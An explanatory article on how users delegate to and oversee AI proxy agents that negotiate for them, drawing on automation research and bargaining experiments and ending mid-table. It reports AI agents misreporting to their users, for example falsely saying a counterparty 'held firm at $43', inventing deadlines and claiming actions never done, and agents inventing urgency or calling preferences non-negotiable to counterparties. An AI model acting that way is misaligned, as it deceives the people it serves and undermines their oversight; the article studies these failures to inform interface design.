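# Delegation and Oversight Interfaces for AI Agents That Act for Their Users

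## What a proxy agent does and why its user must steer it in advance

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that plans a task and carries out the steps itself, for instance by writing messages, filling in forms or paying. A proxy agent is an AI agent that deals with other people, or with their agents, in a user's name and can commit that user to something, such as a price, an appointment or a settlement. The user is the person the agent represents (the literature often says "principal"), and the counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side. Delegation and oversight interfaces are the settings, messages, alerts and records through which users instruct proxy agents, follow their work and correct it.

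A proxy agent differs from a tool that only advises because it can commit its user to an action. When a chatbot drafts a reply to a landlord, the tenant still has to send it, and a poor draft does no harm until she does. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task, and notes that this gives the agent considerable discretion. People give short, incomplete instructions, so the agent has to interpret the request, choose the steps and decide what to report back. In a bargaining experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave players the same language model in three roles. As an Advisor it proposed a move and the player decided, as a Coach it criticised a move the player had drafted, and as a Delegate, the only one of the three roles that makes it a proxy agent, it moved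 on the player's behalf.

Researchers were building proxy agents by about 2000, when agents in the office system Electric Elves rescheduled their users' meetings. By 2026, ordinary consumers could use them too. ChatGPT Agent and Gemini Agent Mode, which Zhu and colleagues give as examples of the Delegate, act without the user's approval at each step. Chen's *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* (2026) reports that Google's "Buy for Me" feature completes a purchase once an item meets the user's price and brand conditions. Google has been rolling it out in the United States since November 2025. Retailers are split over whether to deal with such agents, and Amazon blocks outside ones, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Bisaha's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that people who want the most from an agent must give more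 of their data to technology companies with a mixed record of handling it.

In a purchase like Google's, there is little to bargain over because the shop's price either meets the condition or does not. Cases where the other side responds are harder.

### Real-time conflicts

A conflict here means a clash of interests between people or firms. It happens in real time when the other party can act while the user is busy and delay harms the user. For example, a seller wants a high price and a buyer a low one, and while the seller is thinking, the buyer is writing to other sellers. Two colleagues each want the other to take the early meeting, and the free rooms are filling up. A traveller wants her money back, but the airline's chat agent offers a voucher, and the chat closes after a few minutes of silence. A dispute with a tax office conducted by letter, with sixty days for each reply, does not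 happen in real time. The two sides' interests still differ and the office does respond, but a day's delay does no harm, so an agent can ask its user at every step.

The counterparty also learns from each move. In the game that Zhu and colleagues used, players trade coloured chips that are worth different amounts to each player. Every offer or refusal reveals something about a player's private values, and the others can adjust to it. If a user later withdraws a hasty concession, the other players still know what it revealed.

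Suppose Ana is selling her bicycle through a proxy agent. She is asking $400 and will accept as little as $320, but the buyer does not know her minimum. In the afternoon she is at work and takes 20 minutes on average to answer the agent's messages. In the evening she boards a six-hour flight and does not answer at all. The buyer also uses an agent, so a counter-offer may arrive within seconds of Ana's last offer, at any hour.

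The $320 is a hard limit, a condition the agent must never breach. Ana would also like the buyer to collect the bicycle at the weekend, but that is a soft preference, something she would trade away for enough in return, in this case another $20. If she writes both down before she leaves, together with what the agent should do about low offers and rival buyers, she has given it a standing policy, a set of instructions issued in advance and meant to settle many later decisions. She can also intervene during the sale, at least in the afternoon, and review the result afterwards. How far a user can rely on each of these is an old question in engineering, and most of the useful ideas about it come from work on submarines, chemical plants and aircraft.

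### Levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Murky water and delayed signals can make it hard for an operator on a ship to steer an arm by hand. Under supervisory control, the operator instead sets a task, a computer near the arm carries it out over a short period, and the operator checks the result. In one routine from their laboratory at MIT, the arm repeatedly turns a nut on a bolt, pulls and measures the resistance until the nut comes free, then returns control to the operator.

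Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten levels of automation, from doing everything by hand to leaving everything to the computer. The table paraphrases the later, widely used version of these levels and applies each to an offer of $350 for Ana's bicycle.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens to the $350 offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Ana reads the offer and answers it herself |
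| 2 | Lists all the options | The agent lists accepting, refusing, countering and waiting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent shows two: accept, or counter at $375 |
| 4 | Recommends one | The agent recommends $375 |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The agent sends $375 once Ana says yes |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The agent sends $375 after ten minutes unless Ana stops it |
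| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent sends $375 and notifies Ana |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The agent sends $375; Ana finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it sees fit | The agent sends $375 and may or may not notify Ana |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent sells, and Ana has no say |

The same setting can amount to different levels at different hours. At level 5, each offer waits 20 minutes on average in the afternoon, which a patient buyer may tolerate, but no sale can happen during the flight. At level 6, the user cannot veto a sale during the flight, so for those six hours the setting works like level 7, with the notice arriving after landing.

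A single scale also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of work an agent does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let designers set a separate level for each. Ana's agent could collect messages and compare prices without supervision, but need her approval before accepting an offer. Their model is also based on the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Ana goes from haggling to supervising an agent that haggles, which is not obviously easier.

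### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising an automated system can be hard. It discusses the process industries, where a computer runs the plant in normal conditions and a human operator has to take over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the rare and difficult ones. The operator must also watch a machine that hardly ever fails.

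People are bad at this kind of watching. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Taking over is also hard, because skill fades without practice and good decisions depend on a picture of the current situation that takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to step in must act without that picture, on minimal information.

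Ana's position is much like the plant operator's. If she leaves the afternoon's bargaining to the agent and her phone then shows "$335 if he can collect tonight, accept?", she has not followed the exchange, so she does not know whether the buyer has already raised his offer twice or whether a second buyer stopped replying an hour ago. She can read it all, but that takes the time she was trying to save. Her case differs from the operator's in that she faces one price rather than many interacting variables, and her agent can summarise the exchange in plain language, which no control computer of 1983 could do. However, that summary comes from the same system whose judgement she is supposed to be checking.

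Bainbridge advised leaving some failures to people and others to automation, depending on how quickly a response is needed and how much shutting down costs. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, prepared beforehand. By this reasoning, Ana can keep some decisions for herself in the afternoon, but anything that may come up during the flight needs an answer before she boards.

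She cannot foresee everything. Bainbridge objected that written operating procedures never cover every possibility, so plants train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to fill the gaps. Ana's standing policy will also have gaps, and the agent will fill them.

### Calling plays instead of steering

A delegation interface lets people give instructions without spelling out every step. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman set out the general case in 2007 in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, modelling it on the way people instruct each other. Their favourite example was a sports team's playbook. A coach who calls a play names a goal and a rough method in a word or two, and the players work out the rest. In American football, a "Hail Mary" sends several players far down the field while the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Miller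 (2014) explains in *Trust and Delegation* that calling it without further comment tells the players to do whatever they think best as long as it remains a Hail Mary. The captain can also make the call more specific by telling four players where to run, or use the play as the starting point for a new one. The supervisor chooses how much detail to give, and more detail takes more effort.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft that reduces how much the operator must specify. The operator picks a play such as "Airfield Denial". The software already holds a model of that task, including the approach, attack and return, so the operator need only add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. An automated planner then completes the plan or reports that it cannot, for instance because the aircraft lacks the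 fuel to reach the target. A workable plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections, though the operator could specify far more.

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, which people can combine. Ana might use them like this:

- a goal: sell the bicycle by Sunday;
- a plan: open at $400, wait for a counter-offer, then come down in steps of $20;
- something to avoid: do not give out my address before the buyer has paid;
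- a stipulation, meaning something that must be part of any solution: the buyer pays in full before collecting;
- a policy: a sale tonight is worth $15 more to me than a sale tomorrow.

With the first four, the agent must comply or report that it cannot. A policy in Miller's narrower sense states how much better one outcome is than another. He recommends it when supervisors must issue commands well in advance, for circumstances they largely cannot anticipate. Ana's evening fits that description fairly well, and her standing policy can contain all five.

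Every such instruction also depends on shared rules and priorities that nobody states. A football captain, for example, does not tell players to leave their guns at home. Miller calls these rules and priorities the "backplane" and admits that they complicate the view of delegation as a contract in which the supervisor promises not to blame a subordinate who stays within the instructions. Ana will probably not think to forbid her agent from inventing a rival bidder, so it could invent one and get $390 without breaking any of her written instructions.

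Users of agents built on language models no longer need a list of plays prepared by engineers, because these agents accept ordinary sentences and know a great deal about how people normally behave. But older systems, as Mittal and colleagues observe, worked with a fixed set of actions, and a vague sentence makes it harder to tell exactly what the user has delegated. Miller wrote in 2014 that machines, to date at least, never try to mislead a supervisor about whether they are complying. That assumption is now dated. Mittal and colleagues collected complaints from Reddit, some of them about agents that claimed to have completed actions they had not performed. These reports do not establish that the agents intended to deceive, but a user who relies on such a claim is still misled.

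### What the interface has to supply

The psychologist and engineer Thomas Sheridan later described the supervisor's work as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The wiki article *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* takes this sequence from his 2021 handbook chapter. The supervisor plans and teaches before the agent starts, monitors and intervenes while it works, and learns afterwards.

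Before the agent acts, Ana needs a way to state her goals, limits and preferences that she and the agent understand in the same way. Miller adds that she must know what the agent is and is not good at, so that she can give more detailed instructions where she doubts its ability. Since a language model may misread or ignore an instruction, she also needs permission rules, enforced by software outside the model, that allow an action, block it or send it to her for a decision. The buyer may also want to see a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may do for Ana, before he relies on what the agent tells him.

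While the agent is working, the interface has to keep Ana informed without expecting her to watch it constantly. FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, says an automated system should tell its user its mode, intent, function, output and any failure. For the bicycle, this could be a short notice that the agent is bargaining with one buyer, has offered $375, intends to go no lower than $360 today and has lost contact with a second buyer. Ana also needs a way to transfer control, meaning to take a decision back from the agent or return it, and enough of the history to decide sensibly when she does. None of this helps during the flight. The agent then depends on a fallback action, which is what it does when it has asked and received no answer, and perhaps on an automated reviewer, a separate model or program that judges its proposed actions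 in her place.

Afterwards she needs a record that shows both what she told the agent to do and what it did. Miller regards this comparison as one of the main benefits of explicit delegation, because it lets a supervisor ask whether the subordinate received the instruction, understood it and was able to carry it out. It also exposes overreach, when the agent does something the user's task or instructions didn't authorise. Users may not notice this on their own. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about concrete failures, and the participants considered the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice. These ratings don't measure what people actually overlook, but they suggest that a user should not count on spotting the worst mistakes unaided.

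Even a perfect record of the agent's actions can come too late to undo a mistake. If Ana lands and finds that the agent accepted $325 from the first buyer while another was offering $380, she can see exactly where her instructions fell short, but the first buyer may still expect the bicycle.

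## Choosing between full delegation and moment-to-moment control

Ana could have prevented the $325 sale by insisting on approving every deal. But then the agent couldn't have sold anything until she landed, and by then the buyer offering $380 might have found another bicycle. A user has to decide first how much control to keep, because keeping less means working out more in advance.

With an agent like Zhu and colleagues' Advisor, Ana has to approve, change or reject each proposed move before the agent can continue. If she takes 20 minutes to reply each time, six moves add two hours of waiting. She also has to read enough of the exchange to judge each recommendation. In return, she can catch a bad offer before the buyer sees it, although she can just as easily spoil a good one.

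The user can also propose a move and have the agent comment on it, as the Coach does. Ana writes "$360", and the agent points out that the buyer has raised his offer twice in ten minutes and would probably pay more. This takes Ana the most work, since she has to think of a move, wait for the comment and then decide again. But she stays in practice and keeps a clear picture of the sale, unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who fell out of practice and lost track of what the plant was doing.

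Alternatively, the agent can decide, as the Delegate does, and Ana reads about the decision later. She doesn't have to wait, and the process takes very little of her attention. The quality of the result then depends on how well the agent bargains and how much she told it beforehand.

Many products fall between full delegation and moment-to-moment control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role that remains for the user. An "approver", for example, hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent for something consequential, while an "observer" has an activity log and an emergency off switch. The paper leaves open how to keep approvers from losing interest and approving everything. Approval requests can also be too technical or arrive after the real decision, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, and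 confirming every action can cancel the benefit of delegating.

People still like to keep the final say. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them, from booking travel to giving support during emotional distress. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional matters. In their written answers, they often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or final authority. However, the survey measured only what people want, and a user who keeps the final say may still get a worse result.

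### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

Zhu and colleagues tested this in a game designed for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player's value for a chip of any other colour is private and drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents, they can share the 70-cent difference by trading blue chips for green ones.

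On each turn, one player offers to trade chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline at the same time. If both accept, the trade goes to one of them at random. The game ends after nine turns, and a player's surplus is how much their chips have gained in value. The experimenters know all the private values, so they can calculate the largest total surplus a group could have reached and express the group's actual surplus as a share of that maximum.

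Zhu and colleagues recruited 324 people and put them in groups of three. They left out every group in which someone failed to finish, so the results cover 243 people in 81 groups. Each group played three games in random order, one each with the Advisor, the Coach and the Delegate. In each game, all three players had the same kind of help, and on every turn each player privately chose whether to use it or act alone. Players could read the Delegate's reasons for a move but could not veto or change the move.

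Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three kinds of help. The agent reached 59.5% of the maximum surplus in simulated games among copies of itself, while groups of people without AI had reached 53.7%. The instructions did not tell players that the agent was good at the game.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in group surplus, compared with groups without AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |
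| p-value before correction | 0.888 | 0.506 | 0.033 |
| p-value after correction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Share of offers that players made with AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, offer made by hand | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Another 21% of players wanted no AI at all. Those who preferred the Advisor often said it helped them while leaving them in control, and those who preferred the Delegate mostly liked the reduced effort. Yet only access to the Delegate seemed to raise what groups earned. An increase of 0.084 on a baseline of 0.537 is about 16%, which would be a substantial gain from changing only whether the player or the AI acts.

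The evidence for that gain is only suggestive. A p-value of 0.033 means that if the Delegate had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues made three such comparisons, one for each kind of help, which made it more likely that at least one would produce a low p-value by chance. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gain per player, 0.028 on a baseline of 0.179, was also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.067 before correction.

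### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the modes to a "human filter", in which people ignore, edit or overrule the AI's suggestions and so lose some of their value. In Advisor games, players who asked for a recommended offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time. When they edited it, they more often made the trade smaller than larger. Coaching had even less influence. Only about 31% of players changed their offer after reading the Coach's feedback, and players deciding whether to accept someone else's offer kept their initial answer 96% of the time.

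People also seem to aim for trades that look fair rather than for the largest surplus. Players tended to propose such trades in Qian and colleagues' games without AI, and Zhu and colleagues mention one-for-one swaps as typical. These trades are often too small to capture much of the possible gain. They may still be sensible outside the laboratory, where people can use a modest, even offer to show that they are decent to deal with. Players can't benefit from showing this in a game that ends after nine turns and identifies them only by animal names. Ana will probably never see her buyer again, so she loses little if her agent bargains without such gestures, but two colleagues who clash over a meeting slot every month could lose more.

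The filter does not explain the whole result, however, because AI-assisted offers did about equally well in both kinds of game. They led to 158 accepted trades in Advisor games and 160 in Delegate games, and these trades were worth nearly the same (3.20 and 3.29). Players also used the Advisor for offers slightly more often than they used the Delegate. The large difference was in the offers players made by hand, which yielded 3.11 per trade in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games.

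According to Zhu and colleagues, the Delegates made bolder offers, which improved trading for everyone, including people who never used them. They call this effect a spillover. Players in Delegate games who made all their offers by hand earned 0.218 of the maximum surplus, about 22% more than players in groups without AI. They also earned more than the players who used the Delegate (0.201). If this result holds up, it counts against the fear that AI delegates will exploit people who bargain for themselves.

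But people chose whether to delegate, and good bargainers may have preferred to play by hand. The 22% difference also had a p-value of 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. Advisor games contained just as many good AI offers, yet non-users there gained nothing, which seems inconsistent with the idea that good offers benefit everyone in the market. Zhu and colleagues raise this problem and conclude that self-selection probably explains part of the effect. They also found no clear relation between how often a player's opponents used AI and that player's surplus.

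The experiment is fairly good evidence that people discard useful advice, but much weaker evidence that groups earn more when nobody can discard it.

### Conditions that favoured the Delegate

The experiment's slow model and short time limit put the Advisor and the Coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. With the Coach, drafting an offer, waiting for feedback, reading it and redrafting took 35 to 40 seconds, so players in a hurry may have skipped the help. The delay mattered less with the Delegate, which required no reading or redrafting. Some of the poorer results that seem to come from human judgement may therefore come from these time constraints. A few seconds don't matter to Ana, but her own 20-minute delay would have a similar effect if the buyer were impatient.

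The comparison group is another weakness. For games without AI, Zhu and colleagues reused data from the 216 people in Qian and colleagues' earlier study, who played under the same rules and for similar pay but at a different time. Comparing the three kinds of help with each other is safer, because the same players had all three in random order. In an analysis that also accounted for how often players and their opponents used AI, neither the Advisor nor the Coach did significantly worse than the Delegate.

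The Delegate also had an unusually easy job of representing its user, because the prompt contained the exact value of every chip to that player and nothing else mattered. A real user has to tell the agent things like how to weigh weekend collection against $20, or that there is a second buyer. An agent that moves alone has no later chance to find out that it misunderstood.

Players may have disliked the Delegate partly because they could not stop it. Zhu and colleagues propose a version that announces each move and gives the user, say, 15 seconds to veto it, like level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The user could also set limits beforehand, such as a minimum gain per trade. They have not tested whether people would use this version more or whether it would preserve the extra surplus. A 15-second window would not help someone at work who answers after 20 minutes, and if she feels obliged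 to check every announcement, she will again be supervising each move.

Finally, the other players did not know who was using AI. Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits might disappear if they did, and a later experiment lends this some support. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two can close a deal. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although people made all the decisions. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. They were a little less likely to be part of the final deal (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but most of the loss came from smaller shares in the deals they joined.

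Telling players that the AI was acting for a person hardly changed the gap, which was 16.0 pence per round when the instructions described an independent AI and 14.8 pence when they described a delegate. Ana may therefore lose some money if her agent introduces itself as an AI to a human buyer, and she would avoid that by writing her own messages with the agent's advice. Because the experiment tested human players, it cannot show whether a buyer's agent would treat hers the same way.

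### When the user stays in the conversation

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of gaining access to AI. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead took negotiating agents as their starting point and studied what changes when the user takes part. They ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with 8 language models and 7 games. In five games, the parties' payouts depended only on a price or on how they split a sum of money. One of these resembles Ana's case. The seller lists a road bike for $800 and won't accept less than $650, while the buyer hopes to pay $720 and can go up to $750. In the other two games, the parties divide several kinds of goods, such as food, water and firewood, which they value differently.

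Each game came in two versions. In one, the agent's instructions included its user's preferences, and it negotiated alone. In the other, the agent did not see those preferences and consulted the user first. It could ask again on any turn and needed the user's consent before a deal became final. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. The opposing agent had no user to consult in either version.

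Payouts for the side with a user rose by 13.7% on average. The agents opened with more ambitious offers in some games, conceded in smaller steps and held out longer, making 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. In the bicycle game, payouts rose by 12.4%. The gain ranged from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a statistically insignificant 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

To find out which part of the user's involvement mattered, Pan and colleagues also tested two kinds of less involved user. One participated fully in the opening consultation, then answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you". The other, passive from the start, passed on its private information word for word, left every later question to the agent and accepted whatever deal the agent brought back.

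| User's involvement | Change in payout | Misconduct toward the user | Misconduct toward the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | baseline | cannot occur | 2.6% of runs |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active only in the opening consultation | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

An opening consultation alone produced about half of the gain. The passive user gained nothing, and that user's opening message contained the same facts as the instructions in the version without a user, so the improvement must have come from advice on how to use those facts. In one transcript, the simulated user told the agent to open with "a strong but negotiable proposal" and specified which items to concede first and what to keep private. Ana could write down most of this advice before her flight.

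### Hardened preferences and misleading reports

Involving the user also made agents more likely to present a flexible wish as a fixed condition, which Pan and colleagues call "preference hardening". This happened in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". The simulated users had instructions not to turn wishes into limits, so the hardening probably came from the agents.

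Negotiators have always bluffed like this, and Pan and colleagues do not count it as misconduct. But the bluffing had almost no relation to payouts (a correlation of 0.08), and it can backfire without the user ever knowing. Suppose Ana says she would like the buyer to collect the bicycle at the weekend, and her agent tells the buyer that collection is possible only at the weekend. A buyer who would have paid $20 extra to come on Thursday may leave.

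Six types of behavior count as misconduct, or "misaligned behavior" in the paper's terms. Three are directed at the counterparty: misstating what has happened in the negotiation, inventing urgency, and offering terms that are not up for negotiation. The share of runs with at least one of these rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. The other three are directed at the agent's own user: reporting offers wrongly or incompletely, claiming to have done something it did not do, and inventing urgency. At least one of these occurred in 14.3% of runs with an active user, and wrong or incomplete reports were by far the most common, at 13.0%.

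Such a report can be hard to catch. In one example, a user told the agent to ask for a price of $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent agreed, then accepted $43 without asking for $42. It told the user that the other side had "held firm at $43", and the user approved the deal. Another agent told its user that it would finalise a deal unless it heard otherwise within two minutes, although the game had no such time limit.

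None of the six types of misconduct had a meaningful correlation with the agent's payout, so a user who looks only at the final price would not notice them. Their frequency depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in some way in 50% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. The eight models did not include the strongest ones available in December 2026, and the averages may be a poor guide to any particular agent Ana could choose. Pan and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the misconduct. They chose it because it agreed best with the labels that one of them had given to 229 turns by hand.

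Much of the misbehavior occurred even with a passive user. When the user only ever said "I'll leave it to you", agents still misled the user in 8.6% of runs and misbehaved toward the counterparty in 3.7%. Some increase in misbehavior toward the user is unavoidable, because an agent with nobody to report to cannot misreport. That does not explain the increase in misbehavior toward the counterparty. Longer negotiations with an active user account for about a third of that increase, and Pan and colleagues do not know what causes the rest.

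The two versions may have differed in more than the user's presence, since an agent with a user had to ask for the preferences. Pan and colleagues checked this with a smaller set of models and games by keeping the user but giving the agent the preferences directly. Payouts rose as much as before, and misconduct did not fall. In another test, they removed the final consent step, and misconduct toward the user fell from 13.4% to 4.3% of runs, while the gain in payout stayed about the same (22.5% instead of 24.0% in this smaller set).

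Asking for consent lets the user refuse a deal, so the risk that the agent will describe the deal wrongly is not enough reason to stop asking for approval. In one run, the agent told its user that a proposal included two hats and a ball when it included only the hats. The software attached the actual terms to the request for consent, and the user refused. Attaching the terms did not help the user who paid $43, because the price was correct and only the explanation for it was false. When Ana approves a sale, she should therefore see the actual price and the buyer's last message, not just her agent's account of them.

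### Why user involvement helped in one study and not the other

Zhu and colleagues found the best results when people could not interfere, while Pan and colleagues found better results when a user took part. The two studies seem to give opposite advice, but they differ in who the user was and in what counted as a good result.

The people in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were ordinary volunteers playing an unfamiliar game against the clock, and on average they traded less well than the agent they were correcting. Pan and colleagues' users were capable language models that never got tired or distracted, so adding one amounted to giving the agent a second negotiator to confer with. The benefit depended on which model played the user. In the game about splitting $100, payouts rose by about 25% with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user, but only by about 11% with Claude Sonnet 5. Pan and colleagues did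 not test human users, and some of the gain might vanish with a user who bargains worse than her agent.

Research on other tasks fits this explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but did better than either alone when the people were better. The question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is an exception. Teams got 81.7% of answers right, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on the team and just over a third for people alone. Fewer than 8% of the teams' final answers differed from both of the AIs' answers, so people contributed mainly by recognising which AI answer to trust.

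The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhu and colleagues mainly measured the whole group's surplus, which grows when players find trades that benefit both sides. Pan and colleagues measured one party's payout. In their five games about money, every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses, and the party with a user gained significantly in all five. It did not gain significantly in the two games most like the chip game, where both parties could benefit by trading goods they valued differently. In both studies, then, user involvement did little to increase the total value of a deal, but Pan and colleagues' users helped their own side get a larger share of it.

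That gain may disappear when both sides have a user. In Pan and colleagues' main comparison, only one side had a user, and a buyer and seller negotiating the price of a bicycle cannot both get a better price.

### Matching the arrangement to the decision

Letting the agent decide makes most sense when moves come quickly, the agent bargains at least as well as the user, and she can state in advance what she wants. A single mistake should also do little harm, or something outside the model should prevent the serious ones. Arguing over price with a stranger nearly meets these conditions, provided that the $320 minimum is enforced outside the model and not only stated in the prompt.

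It is better for the agent to propose and the user to decide when there are few decisions, each can wait, and the user knows something the agent doesn't. For example, Ana may have heard from a friend that a certain buyer never turns up. The delay is also worthwhile when a deal is hard to undo or when the relationship matters more than the price. But a user who approves proposals without reading them still has to wait and gets almost none of the protection, much like Pan and colleagues' passive user.

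Having the agent comment on the user's own drafts suits people who want to learn to bargain or who want to choose their own words. If the buyer were Ana's neighbour, she might prefer to write to him herself and have the agent check that she isn't giving away too much. Of the three options, this one protects least against mistakes, given how rarely Zhu and colleagues' players changed their minds after coaching.

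A user can choose different arrangements for different parts of a negotiation. The players in Zhu and colleagues' study divided the work by type of decision, using AI for roughly half of their offers but only a little over a quarter of their replies to other people's offers. Ana could do something similar in the afternoon. The agent would answer questions about the frame size and make offers of $375 or more without asking her, because she would be happy with any of those prices. It would send her any lower offer as a recommendation, together with the buyer's last message. She would be interrupted two or three times and wait perhaps an hour in total. If a buyer becomes impatient, she can let the agent make lower offers without asking.

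Before any of this, she should spend some time on the opening consultation, which takes the least effort of any part of her involvement and provided half of the benefit to users in Pan and colleagues' study. Besides the minimum price, she needs to tell the agent how firmly to bargain, what to concede first and which of her wishes are not requirements. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a coaching phase and offering delegation later, but they have not tested this.

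Ana can no longer approve each offer this evening. She can let the agent sell on its own, or tell it to keep talking to buyers but commit to nothing until she lands. Waiting is safer if she expects several buyers and the bicycle will still be in demand tomorrow, but she will lose any buyer who wants an answer tonight. If she lets the agent sell, it is allowed to accept $325 unless she has told it when such a price is good enough and when to hold out for more.

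## Stating goals, limits and preferences

To decide whether $325 is good enough, the agent needs the information Ana would have used herself, such as what she expects to get tomorrow and how long she would hold out. Her standing policy might look like this.

| Item | Ana's instruction |
|---|---|
| Objective | Sell the bicycle by Sunday for as much as you can. |
| Hard limits | Never agree to less than $320. The buyer pays in full before collecting. |
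| Trade-offs | Weekend collection is worth $20 to me. A sale tonight is worth $15 more than a sale tomorrow. |
| Pace of concession | Open at $400. During the flight, come down slowly at first and never below $340. Before accepting, give any other active buyer ten minutes to make a better offer. |
| Disclosure | Share the photos, the frame size and the repair receipt. Keep my minimum and my flight private, and my address until the buyer has paid. |
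| Conduct | Be friendly but firm. Never mention a rival buyer who does not exist, and never call a price final when it is not. |
| When to ask | Before I board, accept $375 or more without asking, and ask me about anything from $320 up to that. During the flight, decide alone, but leave part-exchanges and other surprises until I land. |
| Expiry | The flight rules end when I land. A newer message from me overrides them. |

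Most of these lines take a minute to write, but the trade-offs and the pace of concession need some arithmetic.

### Limits and trade-offs

The trade-offs let the agent compare offers that differ in more than price. It adds $20 if the buyer will collect at the weekend and $15 if he commits tonight. Suppose two buyers commit tonight, one offering $345 with weekend collection and the other $360 with Thursday collection. The agent values these offers at $380 and $375, so it prefers the first. Without the trade-offs, it would probably take the $360 offer.

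A hard limit overrides this sum. An offer tonight of $310 with weekend collection counts as $345, which beats the $340 for an offer of $325 with Thursday collection, but the agent must refuse it because the price is below $320. If Ana would want the agent to accept it, $320 is not a hard limit for her, and she should set a minimum for the total instead. If a user calls every wish a limit, the agent has nothing to trade. Agents also tend to treat preferences as limits, as the preference hardening in Pan and colleagues' negotiations showed.

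Ana's policy for the afternoon has two price thresholds, $320 and $375. The agent may accept any offer of $375 or more, must ask her about any offer between the two, and must never go below $320. Liu (2026) gave negotiating agents instructions of the same form in *Faithful Delegates?*. Ana can't answer the agent during her flight, so every offer between the thresholds would have to wait. She therefore needs a single threshold for the evening.

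She could use $320, but she can also keep selling tomorrow. Suppose she expects to get about $355 then. Since a sale tonight is worth $15 more to her, $340 tonight is as good as $355 tomorrow. Her floor for the flight is therefore $340, and the agent turns down $325. On Sunday evening, when she has no later chance to sell, she might gladly accept $325.

### The pace of concession

A floor doesn't tell the agent how quickly to approach it. A well-known rule for this comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*. For a seller, it is:

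price(t) = start − (start − floor) · (t/T)^(1/β)

Here t is the time since bargaining began and T is the time allowed, so t/T rises from 0 to 1. β sets how early the agent concedes. Suppose Ana gives her agent 60 minutes to lower its price from $400 to $320, a total concession of $80. At minute 30, t/T is 0.5. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and 0.5 squared is 0.25, so the agent has conceded a quarter of the $80 and asks for $380. If β is 1, it has conceded half. If β is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the agent has conceded about 71%.

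| Minute | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| 15 | $395 | $380 | $360 |
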